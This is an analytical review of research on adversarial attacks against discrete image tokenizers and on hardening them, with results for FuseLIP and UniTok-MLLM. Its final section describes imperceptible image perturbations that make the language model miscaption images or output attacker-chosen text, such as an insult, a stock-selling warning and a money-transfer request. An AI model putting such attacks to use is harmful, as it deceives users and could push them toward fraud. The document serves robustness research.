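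A compromise is to measure the distance between codebook entries instead of embeddings. If c_i(x) is the codebook entry chosen at position i, each side of the comparison can use either h_i or c_i, which gives four variants. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested all four on Imagenette, using the straight-through estimator wherever the gradient has to pass through the quantiser. The table gives FuseLIP's accuracy under attack at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

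| Distance that the attack maximises | FuseLIP-S (%) | FuseLIP-B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ‖h_i(x + δ) − h_i(x)‖, the default | 70.7 / 37.8 / 16.1 | 70.5 / 37.6 / 20.1 |
| ‖h_i(x + δ) − c_i(x)‖ | 70.6 / 39.7 / 17.0 | 71.1 / 42.1 / 21.0 |
| ‖c_i(x + δ) − h_i(x)‖ | 76.3 / 50.5 / 20.7 | 78.6 / 46.9 / 22.0 |
| ‖c_i(x + δ) − c_i(x)‖ | 76.1 / 50.2 / 21.7 | 77.2 / 49.0 / 22.2 |

The two variants that leave the perturbed image unquantised are stronger by 10.5 to 12.7 points on FuseLIP-S at 4/255. Bhagwatkar and colleagues write that all four variants share the same gradient information and differ only in the loss value, which APGD uses to choose its best perturbation. That can't be the whole explanation if their formulas describe what they ran, because the straight-through estimator copies the gradient from the codebook entry to the embedding, and that gradient depends on where the codebook entry is.

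In the earlier codebook with entries (0, 0) and (1, 0), an embedding at (0.3, 0) belongs to (0, 0). The second-row variant pushes the embedding in the direction h − c = (0.3, 0), towards the boundary at 0.5. The third-row variant pushes it in the direction c − h = (−0.3, 0), back towards its own entry. In the fourth row, the difference is zero until the token flips, so the token contributes no push before then. The default doesn't have this problem after its random start, because any existing displacement keeps growing.

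(The paper's verbal descriptions of the second and third variants are the reverse of its formulas. The results fit the formulas better.)

### How close does it come to an end-to-end attack?

Bhagwatkar and colleagues show that the embedding attack is nearly as effective as an end-to-end attack on three classifiers, but not on FuseLIP. Without an attack, FuseLIP-S classifies 86.0% of Imagenette correctly. The embedding attack lowers accuracy to 70.7% at 2/255 and 37.8% at 4/255, while AutoAttack, run end to end with the straight-through estimator, lowers it to 2.6% and 0.0%. Even at 8/255, the embedding attack leaves accuracy far higher than AutoAttack does at 2/255. FuseLIP-B shows the same gap.

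The two sets of figures probably don't come from exactly the same images, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 500 images and 70.7% of 500 is not a whole number. But a 68-point gap is far too large for the choice of images to explain, and they call AutoAttack significantly stronger in their appendix.

Changing too few tokens is not the reason the embedding attack falls short. Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran the attack on 500 ImageNet images and counted how many of the 128 token indices changed on average.

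| Model and radius | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP-S, 2/255 | 124.5 | 76.8 |
| FuseLIP-S, 4/255 | 127.4 | 125.4 |
| FuseLIP-B, 2/255 | 122.8 | 118.3 |
| FuseLIP-B, 4/255 | 127.0 | 126.0 |

At 4/255, a failed attack on FuseLIP-B changes 126 of the 128 tokens and a successful one changes 127. The difference is sizeable only for the smaller model at 2/255, where a failed attack still replaces 60% of the tokens. The rounding step absorbs almost none of the perturbation, yet FuseLIP often gives the right answer when almost none of the original tokens remain.

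If two images drew their 128 tokens independently and uniformly from 8,192 codebook entries, they would match in 0.016 positions on average. Real tokenizers use their codebooks less evenly, but two photographs of different dogs will still usually share few tokens, and FuseLIP has learned to place both near the word "dog". Its embeddings must therefore stay similar when many tokens are replaced, as long as the new tokens describe something similar. During training, FuseLIP may also have learned similar vectors for codebook entries that represent similar content.

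The damage therefore depends on which tokens replace the old ones. The embedding attack chooses them by distance in a space that TiTok organised for reconstructing pictures, where tokens that are far apart may still be close in meaning. AutoAttack follows the gradient of the classification loss and can pick replacements that lead FuseLIP to the wrong class. The same embedding attack does far more damage to zero-shot classification with UniTok, which was trained with captions. This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. The damage also depends on how a model uses the tokens. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) reports that an attack can severely disrupt one use of a tokenizer's output without harming another.

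Mei and colleagues found that the embedding attack on CLIP damaged LLaVA's captions more than a single end-to-end attack did. On FuseLIP, however, the embedding attack, which takes less compute, is a poor substitute for the end-to-end attack, so low damage from it is not evidence of robustness.

### Training the encoder to hold its embeddings still

The defence uses the same distance, with the attacker and the trained encoder on opposite sides. If h is the original encoder, kept frozen, and h′ is the copy under training, Bhagwatkar and colleagues solve

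min over h′ of Σ_x [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of Σ_i ‖h′_i(x + δ) − h_i(x)‖² ]

This is FARE's objective with TiTok's embeddings in place of CLIP's class token. Training takes one pass through ImageNet and updates only the encoder.

Keeping the codebook fixed matters because FuseLIP has its own learned vector for each index. If training changed the codebook entries, an index could represent different visual content, but FuseLIP would still use the vector it learned for the old content.

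Because the embeddings are quantised, training does not have to remove the whole shift caused by an attack. Suppose the original embedding of a clean image is (0.1, 0), and after training the embedding of the attacked image is (0.3, 0). Both give the token (0, 0), so FuseLIP receives the same input.

However, the objective isn't designed to use this slack. The harmless shift above gives a loss of 0.2² = 0.04. A shift from (0.48, 0) to (0.52, 0) flips the token but gives a loss of only 0.0016, one twenty-fifth as much. Training therefore reduces errors that the quantiser would have erased anyway, and it can leave small errors near a boundary, which the quantiser then enlarges. A loss that accounted for the distance to the nearest boundary might do better.

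FuseLIP's tolerance for changed tokens is also limited on clean images. FuseLIP's transformer is frozen and receives only tokens, so any drop in clean accuracy after the encoder swap must come from clean images whose tokens have changed.

### Results on FuseLIP

The table gives results for FuseLIP-B with the original TiTok and with encoders trained for robustness at four radii. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at attack radii of 2/255 and 4/255, in per cent. The attacks are end to end, using AutoAttack for the two classification tests and 100 steps of APGD for the two retrieval tests.

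| Test | Original TiTok | Hardened at 4/255 | Hardened at 8/255 | Hardened at 12/255 | Hardened at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 93.6 / 2.6 / 0.0 | 91.8 / 63.6 / 36.6 | 89.6 / 69.0 / 48.8 | 87.0 / 71.4 / 51.0 | 83.4 / 66.6 / 50.0 |
| Caltech101 | 74.4 / 0.6 / 0.0 | 73.0 / 48.2 / 20.8 | 72.4 / 51.6 / 32.8 | 67.6 / 51.2 / 36.8 | 61.2 / 47.6 / 37.4 |
| OI-Crop | 71.8 / 7.4 / 0.8 | 66.2 / 50.6 / 26.0 | 62.0 / 48.8 / 35.8 | 56.2 / 49.0 / 36.8 | 50.0 / 47.2 / 35.8 |
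| OI-Pos | 69.2 / 5.4 / 1.4 | 67.2 / 46.0 / 24.6 | 64.8 / 51.2 / 35.6 | 61.6 / 49.6 / 35.2 | 59.4 / 48.8 / 39.2 |
| Average | 77.3 / 4.0 / 0.6 | 74.6 / 52.1 / 27.0 | 72.2 / 55.2 / 38.3 | 68.1 / 55.3 / 40.0 | 63.5 / 52.6 / 40.6 |

Without hardening, FuseLIP is as vulnerable as the original CLIP. Hardening the encoder at 8/255 raises the average score under attack at 2/255 from 4.0% to 55.2%, but lowers the score on clean images by 5.1 points. The training used neither the end-to-end attacks nor the retrieval tasks in this evaluation.

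Increasing the training radius from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 2.4 points and raises accuracy under attack at 4/255 by 11.3 points, which seems a worthwhile tradeoff. Increasing it further to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 8.7 points, while accuracy under attack rises by only 2.3 points at 4/255 and falls by 2.6 at 2/255. Differences of two or three points on a single test mean little with about 500 images, but the drop in clean accuracy appears on all four tests.

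Training at 4/255 protects poorly against attacks at 4/255, but doubling the training radius helps a lot. One plausible reason is that training uses an embedding attack, which is weaker than the attack used in evaluation, and a larger radius partly makes up for the difference.

Clean accuracy falls most on OI-Crop, from 71.8% to 50.0% at the largest training radius. On OI-Pos, the robust accuracies look less impressive when compared with guessing, which would score 26.6% under any attack. Under attack at 4/255, FuseLIP-B scores 24.6% when hardened at that radius and nine points above the guessing rate when hardened at 8/255.

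The smaller model, FuseLIP-S, behaves much the same. With the original tokenizer, it averages 70.2% on clean images, 4.4% under attack at 2/255 and 0.4% at 4/255. With the tokenizer hardened at 8/255, the averages are 67.3%, 49.7% and 33.2%. FuseLIP-S is less accurate than FuseLIP-B both before and after hardening, but hardening reduces its clean accuracy by less.

### How much weight the robust accuracies can bear

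All gradient-based end-to-end attacks on FuseLIP rely on the straight-through estimator. With the original tokenizer, its gradients are good enough to bring accuracy to almost zero. They may work less well after the tokenizer is hardened, because the embeddings move less and more attack steps may pass without changing any token.

APGD could be especially affected because it halves its step size when the loss stops improving, and the loss is flat as long as no token changes. It starts with long steps, which reduces the risk, but it might still shorten them before the embeddings reach a boundary. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free random search, which partly guards the classification results against this problem. The retrieval results have no such check, so they are less certain. A stronger test would also compute gradients through a weighted average of nearby codebook entries, which changes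 smoothly as the embedding moves, unlike the hard nearest-entry rule.

The token counts after hardening are a reason for caution. For encoders hardened at 8/255 or more, Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the embedding attack changed an average of 0.0 tokens per image, in both models and at both radii. They take this as a sign that the hardened encoders produce stable tokens. An average that rounds to 0.0 means that at most about 25 of the 64,000 tokens in the 500 images changed.

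The other results show that tokens can change within the same radius. AutoAttack at 4/255 lowers the Imagenette accuracy of FuseLIP-S, hardened at 8/255, from 84.2% to 46.8%. AutoAttack must change tokens to do this, because FuseLIP gives the same output for the same tokens. Harmful perturbations therefore exist for more than a third of the images, but the embedding attack evidently misses them. The near-perfect stability reflects what the encoder was trained against, and perhaps also a failure in the embedding attack's search.

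The zeros also appear in the columns for successful attacks, where they can't be taken literally, because an attack that changes no tokens cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one. Those cells must stand for attacks that never succeeded, or for images that FuseLIP already got wrong.

Comparing FuseLIP with CLIP also needs care. FARE-4 keeps 52.4% accuracy on ImageNet's thousand-class test at 2/255, but the FuseLIP figures come from easier classification tests and from retrieval, and the models differ in size and training data. Schlarmann and colleagues also trained models with continuous image encoders, which are a better control because they are similar to FuseLIP in total size and use the same data. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked only models built on tokenizers. Hardening and attacking the continuous models under the same rules would show much more directly what the quantiser contributes.

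### Compared with end-to-end adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training uses the task loss and updates the whole model. To compare it with their own label-free method, Bhagwatkar and colleagues first trained a vision-transformer classifier for Imagenette on top of a frozen TiTok. They then trained the encoder, codebook and classifier together on attacked, labelled images at 4/255, and put the resulting tokenizer into FuseLIP for the retrieval tests. The comparison also includes two tokenizers hardened with the label-free method at 8/255, one trained on ImageNet and the other on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images almost three times as large.

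These are the figures as printed in their paper, clean and at 2/255, in per cent. "Label-free" is the embedding-based training.

| Training | Imagenette | OI-Pos | OI-Crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 75.8 / 0.0 | 69.2 / 5.4 | 71.8 / 7.4 |
| End to end, with labels | 90.6 / 79.4 | 31.8 / 21.6 | 15.2 / 9.6 |
| Label-free, ImageNet | 84.2 / 64.4 | 58.0 / 48.0 | 60.4 / 42.2 |
| Label-free, CC3M | 87.6 / 67.0 | 57.4 / 49.2 | 63.6 / 49.6 |

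End-to-end training does better on its own ten-class task, with 79.4% against 64.4%. Its clean accuracy is also higher than the original tokenizer's, presumably because the encoder, previously trained only for reconstruction, could adapt to the ten classes. In FuseLIP, however, the same tokenizer gives clean accuracy only about five points above chance on both retrieval tasks.

This matches the pattern in CLIP encoders, where TeCoA, which trains on class names, did better on ImageNet, and FARE, which trains without labels, worked better in LLaVA. But the comparison puts the supervised method at a disadvantage, because it was trained on only ten classes, while the label-free method was trained on all of ImageNet. The supervised method also updated the codebook, and FuseLIP's transformer could not adapt to the change. Either difference could have caused much of the collapse. A fairer test would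 train with labels on all of ImageNet and leave the codebook unchanged.

The label-free method is also faster than supervised training. For TiTok and FuseLIP-S, one training step took 1.17 seconds per sample instead of 2.56, a 2.2-fold speedup, because the method computes gradients through the tokenizer's 25.8 million encoder parameters rather than the full model's 68 million. The speedup should be much larger when the tokenizer feeds a language model with seven billion parameters.

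### Mixed-up rows, and what they hide about training data

The last two rows of that table seem to come from models of different sizes, so they don't support Bhagwatkar and colleagues' conclusion that the larger dataset helps. Every figure in the ImageNet row also appears in the detailed results for FuseLIP-S hardened at 8/255, and every figure in the CC3M row appears in those for FuseLIP-B. The improvement from 64.4% to 67.0% on Imagenette is therefore between a small model and a larger one.

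In both rows, the two retrieval columns also look swapped. The detailed results give FuseLIP-S 58.0% on OI-Crop and 60.4% on OI-Pos, the reverse of the assignment above, and the same is true of the CC3M row. The row for the original tokenizer belongs to FuseLIP-B and has its retrieval columns in the right order. The row for end-to-end training has no counterpart to check against. Swapping its columns would put OI-Pos at 15.2%, well below chance, so the printed order is more likely, though retrieval collapses in either case.

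The mix-up also makes the 15-point gap on Imagenette less reliable. According to the table's caption, the Imagenette column comes from the separate classifier, but the 84.2% and 64.4% are identical to FuseLIP-S's own zero-shot results. If they came from the classifier, hardening the encoder would have raised its clean accuracy by more than eight points, which would be odd for this kind of training. More likely, the 79.4% and 64.4% belong to two different models, one with a classifier trained for the task and one without. Supervised training probably performs better on its own task, but the size of its lead is unknown.

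The authors' project page repeats the main FuseLIP results and not this comparison, so it corrects none of these figures.

The detailed results can be used to compare training data with the model size and radius held constant. The figures are averages over the four tests, for clean images and for images attacked at 2/255 and 4/255.

| Model and training radius | Hardened on ImageNet (%) | Hardened on CC3M (%) |
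|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP-S, 8/255 | 67.3 / 49.7 / 33.2 | 64.8 / 48.2 / 31.3 |
| FuseLIP-S, 16/255 | 61.6 / 47.8 / 36.9 | 59.3 / 45.4 / 34.5 |
| FuseLIP-B, 8/255 | 72.2 / 55.2 / 38.3 | 70.3 / 54.5 / 37.8 |
| FuseLIP-B, 16/255 | 63.5 / 52.6 / 40.6 | 62.0 / 51.3 / 38.7 |

The ImageNet encoders score 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than the CC3M encoders in all twelve comparisons. In the appendix, Bhagwatkar and colleagues call the differences negligible and say they prefer ImageNet because it is smaller, which contradicts the conclusion in their main text. The appendix is more reliable. The clearest difference is on clean OI-Crop images at a training radius of 8/255, where the CC3M encoders of both sizes score almost five points lower. Under attack, the two score about the same on that test.

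CLIP encoders adversarially trained on web-scale data were much more robust than those trained with FARE's two passes through ImageNet. Nearly tripling the data brought no similar gain for TiTok. But that increase was small by comparison, and the training still tied the new encoder to the original's embeddings, so TiTok might still gain from far more data or a looser objective. The experiment does show that unlabelled web images work almost as well as the images on which TiTok was first trained.

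## UniTok, alone and inside a language model

UniTok was trained with captions and can classify images by itself, much as CLIP does. TiTok was not, so FuseLIP's transformer had to learn from other data what TiTok's tokens mean. UniTok also supplies the image input of UniTok-MLLM, a language model with seven billion parameters. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked UniTok in both roles, with and without hardening its encoder. Comparing the two roles shows how much of the protection measured on the classifier remains when a language model uses the tokens.

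### Eight small codebooks instead of one

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *UniTok*, wanted one tokenizer for two jobs. A model that generates images needs tokens with enough visual detail to rebuild a picture, while a model that answers questions needs tokens that capture what the picture shows. They therefore added CLIP's training loss to the usual tokenizer loss:

L = L_recon + L_contra

L_recon is the tokenizer loss, and L_contra makes an image's quantised features similar to its caption's vector. Ma and colleagues trained UniTok with one pass over DataComp-1B, a public collection of 1.28 billion image-text pairs.

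The caption term substantially improves question answering. In one comparison, a model scored 56.3% on VQAv2 with a tokenizer trained only for reconstruction and 69.1% with one trained on both terms.

Ma and colleagues also found that rounding loses information that question answering needs. When they replaced continuous vectors with entries from a codebook of about 16,000, accuracy fell by 2.1 points on average. Making the codebook much bigger doesn't easily fix this, because training tends to leave many of its entries unused.

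Their solution is multi-codebook quantisation. UniTok divides a 256 × 256 image into a grid of 16 × 16 positions and computes a vector of 64 numbers for each. It cuts this vector into eight chunks of eight numbers, f_1 to f_8, and looks up each chunk in a separate codebook, Z_1 to Z_8, with 4,096 entries:

ĥ = [Q(Z_1, f_1), Q(Z_2, f_2), …, Q(Z_8, f_8)]

Q returns the nearest entry, and the brackets join the eight results into one vector. Since 4,096 is 2^12, the eight choices give each position 2^96 possible combinations, although the tokenizer stores only 32,768 entries. A whole image takes 256 × 8 × 12 = 24,576 bits, almost 15 times as many as TiTok uses.

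With one codebook, an embedding that crosses a boundary gets a completely new vector. UniTok splits the vector into eight chunks, so a crossing in one chunk replaces only eight of the 64 numbers. However, crossings should affect more positions, because any of the eight chunks can cross. If an attack gives every chunk an independent 10% chance of changing, the chance that a position keeps all eight of its indices is 0.9^8, or 43%. The other 57% of positions change, but usually in only one or two chunks.

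UniTok's output therefore changes in smaller steps, more like a continuous encoder's. Whether this helps the defender or the attacker is an open question, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues list the effect of codebook size as a topic for future work.

Finer rounding probably helps an end-to-end attacker compute gradients. Huh and colleagues showed that the distance between an embedding and its codebook entry bounds the error of the straight-through estimator. Ma and colleagues measured a quantisation loss 15 to 45 times lower than with residual quantisation, an alternative in which each further code corrects the error left by the previous ones. Neither paper reports the estimator's accuracy on UniTok itself.

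### Zero-shot classification under attack

For zero-shot classification, a small projection module converts UniTok's quantised features into a vector that can be compared with text vectors. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report 67.3% accuracy on clean ImageNet images. Ma and colleagues report 70.8% for their default version and 78.6% for a version that started from the weights of an existing CLIP-style model. The 67.3% is probably for the default version, tested on fewer images or with differently worded class sentences, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues don't give the number of images or the wording they used for ImageNet.

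They hardened UniTok's encoder the same way as TiTok's, then ran AutoAttack end to end. Each table cell lists the percentage accuracy on clean images, then under attack at 2/255 and 4/255.

| Test | Original UniTok | Hardened at 4/255 | Hardened at 8/255 | Hardened at 12/255 | Hardened at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 99.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 99.2 / 92.1 / 75.0 | 97.8 / 91.5 / 82.7 | 95.6 / 88.7 / 81.4 | 92.7 / 86.3 / 79.6 |
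| Caltech101 | 85.7 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 81.2 / 56.9 / 22.4 | 77.4 / 63.5 / 43.9 | 72.4 / 60.1 / 47.6 | 65.3 / 57.5 / 44.6 |
| ImageNet | 67.3 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 66.9 / 31.9 / 10.5 | 58.3 / 40.3 / 23.6 | 50.4 / 36.5 / 25.6 | 42.3 / 32.1 / 23.6 |

The original tokenizer gets no images right on any of the three datasets when attacked at 2/255. Neither its training on captions nor its 2^96 possible combinations per position protected it from the attack.

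Hardening the tokenizer at a radius of 4/255 lowers accuracy on clean ImageNet images by just 0.4 points, but accuracy under an attack of the same radius is only 10.5%. Doubling the training radius to 8/255 raises accuracy under that attack to 23.6% and lowers clean accuracy by another 8.6 points. Going to 12/255 adds only two more points under the 4/255 attack and lowers clean accuracy by a further 7.9 points. The tokenizer hardened at 16/255 is worse than the one hardened at 12/255 on all three datasets, with or without an attack, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that this radius may be excessive.

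The number of classes greatly affects these figures. The tokenizer hardened at 8/255 keeps 82.7% accuracy at 4/255 on Imagenette but 23.6% on ImageNet, even though Imagenette's photographs come from ten of the ImageNet classes. An attack that makes one breed of dog look like another causes an error among ImageNet's thousand classes, but Imagenette's ten classes are very different from one another, so the nearest wrong class is much further away. The high Imagenette scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the tokenizer preserves fine distinctions.

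### Beside the hardened CLIP encoders

ImageNet is the only classification test that the UniTok and CLIP experiments share. FARE-4, the CLIP encoder hardened without labels at 4/255, scored 70.4% on clean images, 52.4% at 2/255 and 33.3% at 4/255. Every hardened UniTok scored lower than FARE-4 on clean images and at both radii, but the set-ups differ in several ways.

| | Hardened UniTok | FARE |
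|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ViTamin-L/16, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, plus a quantiser | ViT-L/14, a transformer |
| Input size | 256 × 256 | 224 × 224 |
| Clean accuracy before hardening | 67.3% | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuning | One pass through ImageNet | Two passes through ImageNet |
| Features that training holds in place | 64 numbers at each of 256 positions | The class token |
| Attack | AutoAttack with straight-through gradients | Two versions of APGD with exact gradients |

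Some of these differences make UniTok look worse than it is. Its training had half as many passes, its larger input gives the attacker 31% more colour values to change, and AutoAttack adds further attacks to the two forms of APGD. The straight-through gradients may instead make UniTok's scores too high. The starting points also differ, since Ma and colleagues say one pass over their data is too little for the caption training to converge.

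So the comparison can't show whether a quantiser makes an encoder easier or harder to protect. It does rule out a benefit large enough to show despite the other differences, because at equal training radius FARE keeps about three times as much accuracy at 4/255.

Ma and colleagues trained a series of models that would allow a much cleaner comparison. To find out why tokenizers lag behind CLIP, they started with a CLIP-style encoder, compressed its vectors, then added a quantiser, and then the reconstruction loss. They trained each version from scratch on the same 512 million image-text pairs. Hardening and attacking the versions from just before and just after the quantiser was added would isolate its effect.

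### An attack that stops working after hardening

The embedding attack is nearly as destructive as AutoAttack on the original UniTok. At 2/255, it lowers ImageNet accuracy to 0.0% and Imagenette accuracy to 7.1%, while FuseLIP keeps about 70% accuracy on Imagenette under the same kind of attack.

UniTok's training on captions may contribute to this difference, because it partly arranges the embeddings by meaning, so a large shift is likely to change the meaning too. But captions can't be the whole explanation, because TiTok had no caption training, and the embedding attack still did almost as much damage as an end-to-end attack to the classifier trained directly on its codebook vectors. That classifier and UniTok both use the codebook vectors directly, so a large shift in an embedding is also a large shift in the classifier's input. FuseLIP uses its own vector for each index, so a large shift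 in the codebook embedding may be a small one in FuseLIP's input.

After hardening, the embedding attack and AutoAttack give completely different results. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| Tokenizer | Clean | Embedding attack at 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original UniTok | 67.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hardened at 4/255 | 66.9 | 66.3 / 62.5 / 17.7 / 0.8 | 10.5 |
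| Hardened at 8/255 | 58.3 | 61.7 / 61.5 / 42.9 / 3.8 | 23.6 |
| Hardened at 12/255 | 50.4 | 53.0 / 53.0 / 49.8 / 11.1 | 25.6 |
| Hardened at 16/255 | 42.3 | 44.2 / 44.2 / 43.7 / 19.6 | 23.6 |

The tokenizer hardened at 4/255 loses only about four points of accuracy to the embedding attack at that radius, but AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 10.5%. Testing the defence only with the attack used in training would overestimate its robust accuracy by a factor of six.

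Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran the embedding attack on four hardened tokenizers, using three classification and three question-answering datasets. In 17 of the 24 rows of results, accuracy at 2/255 and at 4/255 is identical to the last printed digit. Doubling the radius should increase the damage if the attack does any. The most likely reason is that the attack changes hardly any indices at these radii, so the classifier or language model receives the same input as before. The paper gives no token counts for UniTok that would confirm this.

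Several hardened tokenizers score higher under attack than on clean images; the one hardened at 8/255 goes from 58.3% to 61.7%. That is a large gain for an attack that seems to change almost nothing, though an attack without labels could improve a few predictions by accident. The clean scores are the same as in the AutoAttack results, so the clean and attacked scores here may come from different samples of images. In that case, 61.7% is close to the tokenizer's clean accuracy on the attacked sample.

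A bug is unlikely to have disabled the attack, because the attack works at larger radii. Every hardened tokenizer loses almost no accuracy at half its training radius or less. Losses begin at the training radius and become severe beyond it. Accuracy falls to 17.7% at 8/255 for the tokenizer hardened at 4/255, and to 3.8% at 16/255 for the one hardened at 8/255. Training appears to have made the embedding distance flat around each clean image, roughly as far out as the training attack searched.

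As with FuseLIP, AutoAttack shows that harmful perturbations exist inside that region. The embedding attack looks for the largest shift within the same radius, so a perfect search would find one at least as large as any that AutoAttack causes. Either the largest shifts are harmless, or the search gets stuck and misses them. One could check by comparing how far the two attacks move the embeddings. If AutoAttack moves them further, the embedding attack's search has failed.

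In both cases, the embedding attack measures whether training achieved its own objective, and only the end-to-end results show how well the defence works.

### Answering questions with hardened tokens

UniTok-MLLM uses LLaMA-2-7B as its language model. It joins the eight codebook vectors at each position in the image grid, and a small network converts the result into a vector like those the language model uses for words. Each image adds 256 vectors to the input. Ma and colleagues trained the model on 10 million text documents and 60 million captioned images, then on 3 million examples of image generation and question answering.

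FuseLIP learns a new vector for each index, which would not work here because there are 2^96 combinations. UniTok-MLLM instead reuses the codebook vectors, so entries that are close together in a codebook give the language model similar inputs. A small change in the tokens is therefore more likely to stay small, but an attacker who can move the embeddings far can also move the language model's input far.

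Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested the model on VQAv2, OK-VQA, which needs outside knowledge, and GQA, which asks about objects and how they relate to each other. They prompted the model to answer with a single word or phrase. Their end-to-end attack combined three searches. One ran APGD for 100 steps, at reduced numerical precision, to make the correct answer less likely. They used the other two to push the model toward the answers "maybe" and "word", respectively.

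Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under this attack at 2/255 and 4/255, in per cent.

| Questions | Original tokenizer | Hardened at 4/255 | Hardened at 8/255 | Hardened at 12/255 | Hardened at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 73.2 / 14.4 / 8.5 | 67.4 / 50.5 / 44.4 | 62.7 / 52.4 / 46.6 | 61.6 / 52.1 / 45.7 | 57.5 / 49.7 / 43.7 |
| OK-VQA | 59.6 / 2.1 / 0.8 | 53.0 / 38.8 / 29.9 | 49.2 / 40.3 / 32.8 | 46.7 / 39.4 / 33.9 | 45.1 / 38.8 / 32.2 |
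| GQA | 68.0 / 13.4 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 46.2 / 31.4 | 65.4 / 48.4 / 38.8 | 64.2 / 49.4 / 40.2 | 61.2 / 48.4 / 40.0 |
| Average | 66.9 / 10.0 / 6.4 | 62.5 / 45.2 / 35.2 | 59.1 / 47.1 / 39.4 | 57.5 / 47.0 / 40.0 | 54.6 / 45.6 / 38.6 |

The gains are large, given that the language model had no adversarial training and the tokenizer's training involved no questions. Adversarially training the tokenizer at 8/255 raises average accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 6.4% to 39.4%. Larger training radii give no further gain. The GQA figures are all multiples of 0.2%, which fits a sample of 500 questions. With so few questions, the differences under attack between training at 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 are too small to matter. The fall in clean accuracy is easier to trust because it continues with each increase in training radius on all three datasets.

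Hardening the tokenizer at 8/255 lowers the language model's clean accuracy by 7.8 points on average, with drops of more than ten points on both VQAv2 and OK-VQA but only 2.6 on GQA. At 4/255, the tokenizer loses only 0.4 points on ImageNet, but the language model loses 5.8 on VQAv2 and 6.6 on OK-VQA. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a language model loses when its tokenizer is hardened. Ma and colleagues had found a similar mismatch without any attacks. The version of UniTok that started from CLIP-style weights was nearly eight points better than the default on ImageNet, but 2.5 points worse on VQAv2 when they put both into LLaVA.

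As in classification, the embedding attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Against the tokenizer hardened at 8/255, the embedding attack at 4/255 leaves the average score at its clean value of 59.1%, while the end-to-end attack removes a third of the correct answers. The embedding attack is much weaker even on the original tokenizer, where it leaves 38.1% on VQAv2 at 4/255, compared with 8.5% for the end-to-end attack. The 38.1% is almost the same as the 38.4% that Mei and colleagues measured on LLaVA with their own embedding attack at this radius, probably because UniTok-MLLM, too, can guess some answers from the question alone.

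The scores at the largest radius, 16/255, roughly indicate how many questions this applies to. The embedding attack has done most of its damage by then, but the original model still answers 30.6% of VQAv2, 21.8% of OK-VQA and 37.0% of GQA correctly. The tokenizer hardened at 8/255 scores hardly more on GQA, 38.8%, under the end-to-end attack at 4/255. The two GQA scores aren't directly comparable, because the end-to-end attack pushes the model towards wrong answers. Still, the model may have reached some of the correct answers in that 38.8% without extracting the right information from the image.

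### Is UniTok-MLLM really more robust than LLaVA?

On VQAv2, UniTok was more robust than CLIP, the reverse of the ImageNet result. LLaVA with FARE-4 scored 68.3% on clean images, 40.7% under attack at 2/255 and 30.5% at 4/255. UniTok-MLLM with the tokenizer hardened at 4/255 scored nearly the same on clean images, 67.4%, but 50.5% and 44.4% under the same two attack sizes.

It is too early to credit the quantiser with this. At 4/255, the attacks reduced the accuracy of undefended LLaVA to 0.0%, but left undefended UniTok-MLLM with 8.5%, and with 10.0% on GQA. Yet the same tokenizer classifies no ImageNet images correctly at 2/255. An attacker who could reliably steer the language model would make it answer "maybe" to every question, bringing accuracy close to zero. The 8.5% therefore suggests that the attack's search was incomplete even on the undefended model, and it may have missed more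 on the hardened ones.

One likely cause is that Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA more thoroughly, whereas Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe a single untargeted run at reduced precision. The other is that the straight-through gradients may be misleading. Neither the question-answering attack nor the one in FuseLIP's retrieval tests includes a gradient-free search, which could reveal this.

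The improvement over the original tokenizer is well supported, but UniTok-MLLM's lead over LLaVA with FARE is not yet. An attack with more steps, full precision and several random starts would show how much of that lead remains.

### Captions that describe another picture

The question-answering attacks succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tried to control what UniTok-MLLM writes when asked to describe an image.

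In one set of examples, the attacker has access only to the tokenizer. The attacker chooses a second image and moves the first image's embeddings towards the second's for 2,000 steps at 4/255. If enough positions end up with the second image's codebook entries, the language model receives roughly the input that the second image would have produced, and its caption describes that image.

The three published example attacks worked on the original tokenizer. The model described a plate of fruit as a resting Samoyed dog, a train at a station as a panda in a zoo, and a police officer on a motorcycle as a cyclist near the Eiffel Tower. The attacked photographs would look nearly unchanged to a person. With the tokenizer hardened at 8/255, the captions still described fruit, a train and a motorcyclist.

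The hardened model's caption under attack differs slightly from its caption for the clean image for the fruit and the train, but the two are identical for the motorcyclist. If the model generates text without random sampling, the attack must have changed some tokens in the first two cases, but not enough to change the subject of the caption. The hardened tokenizer also seems to lose some detail on clean images, since the model's caption for the third photograph mentions a motorcyclist but not a police officer.

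In the other set of examples, the attacker had access to the whole model and tried to make it output an exact sentence. The targets were an insult, a warning to sell shares because the markets are crashing, and a request to transfer money to an account. Under attack, the original model output each of these instead of describing the image. The hardened model still described the zebras, the tennis player and the pedestrian in the photographs.

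This second attack can produce text unrelated to any image, but it needs gradients through seven billion parameters. An attacker with only the tokenizer can only make the model write what it would write for some other image. For a product built on a public tokenizer, the tokenizer-only attack may still be the more realistic threat because it takes less compute.

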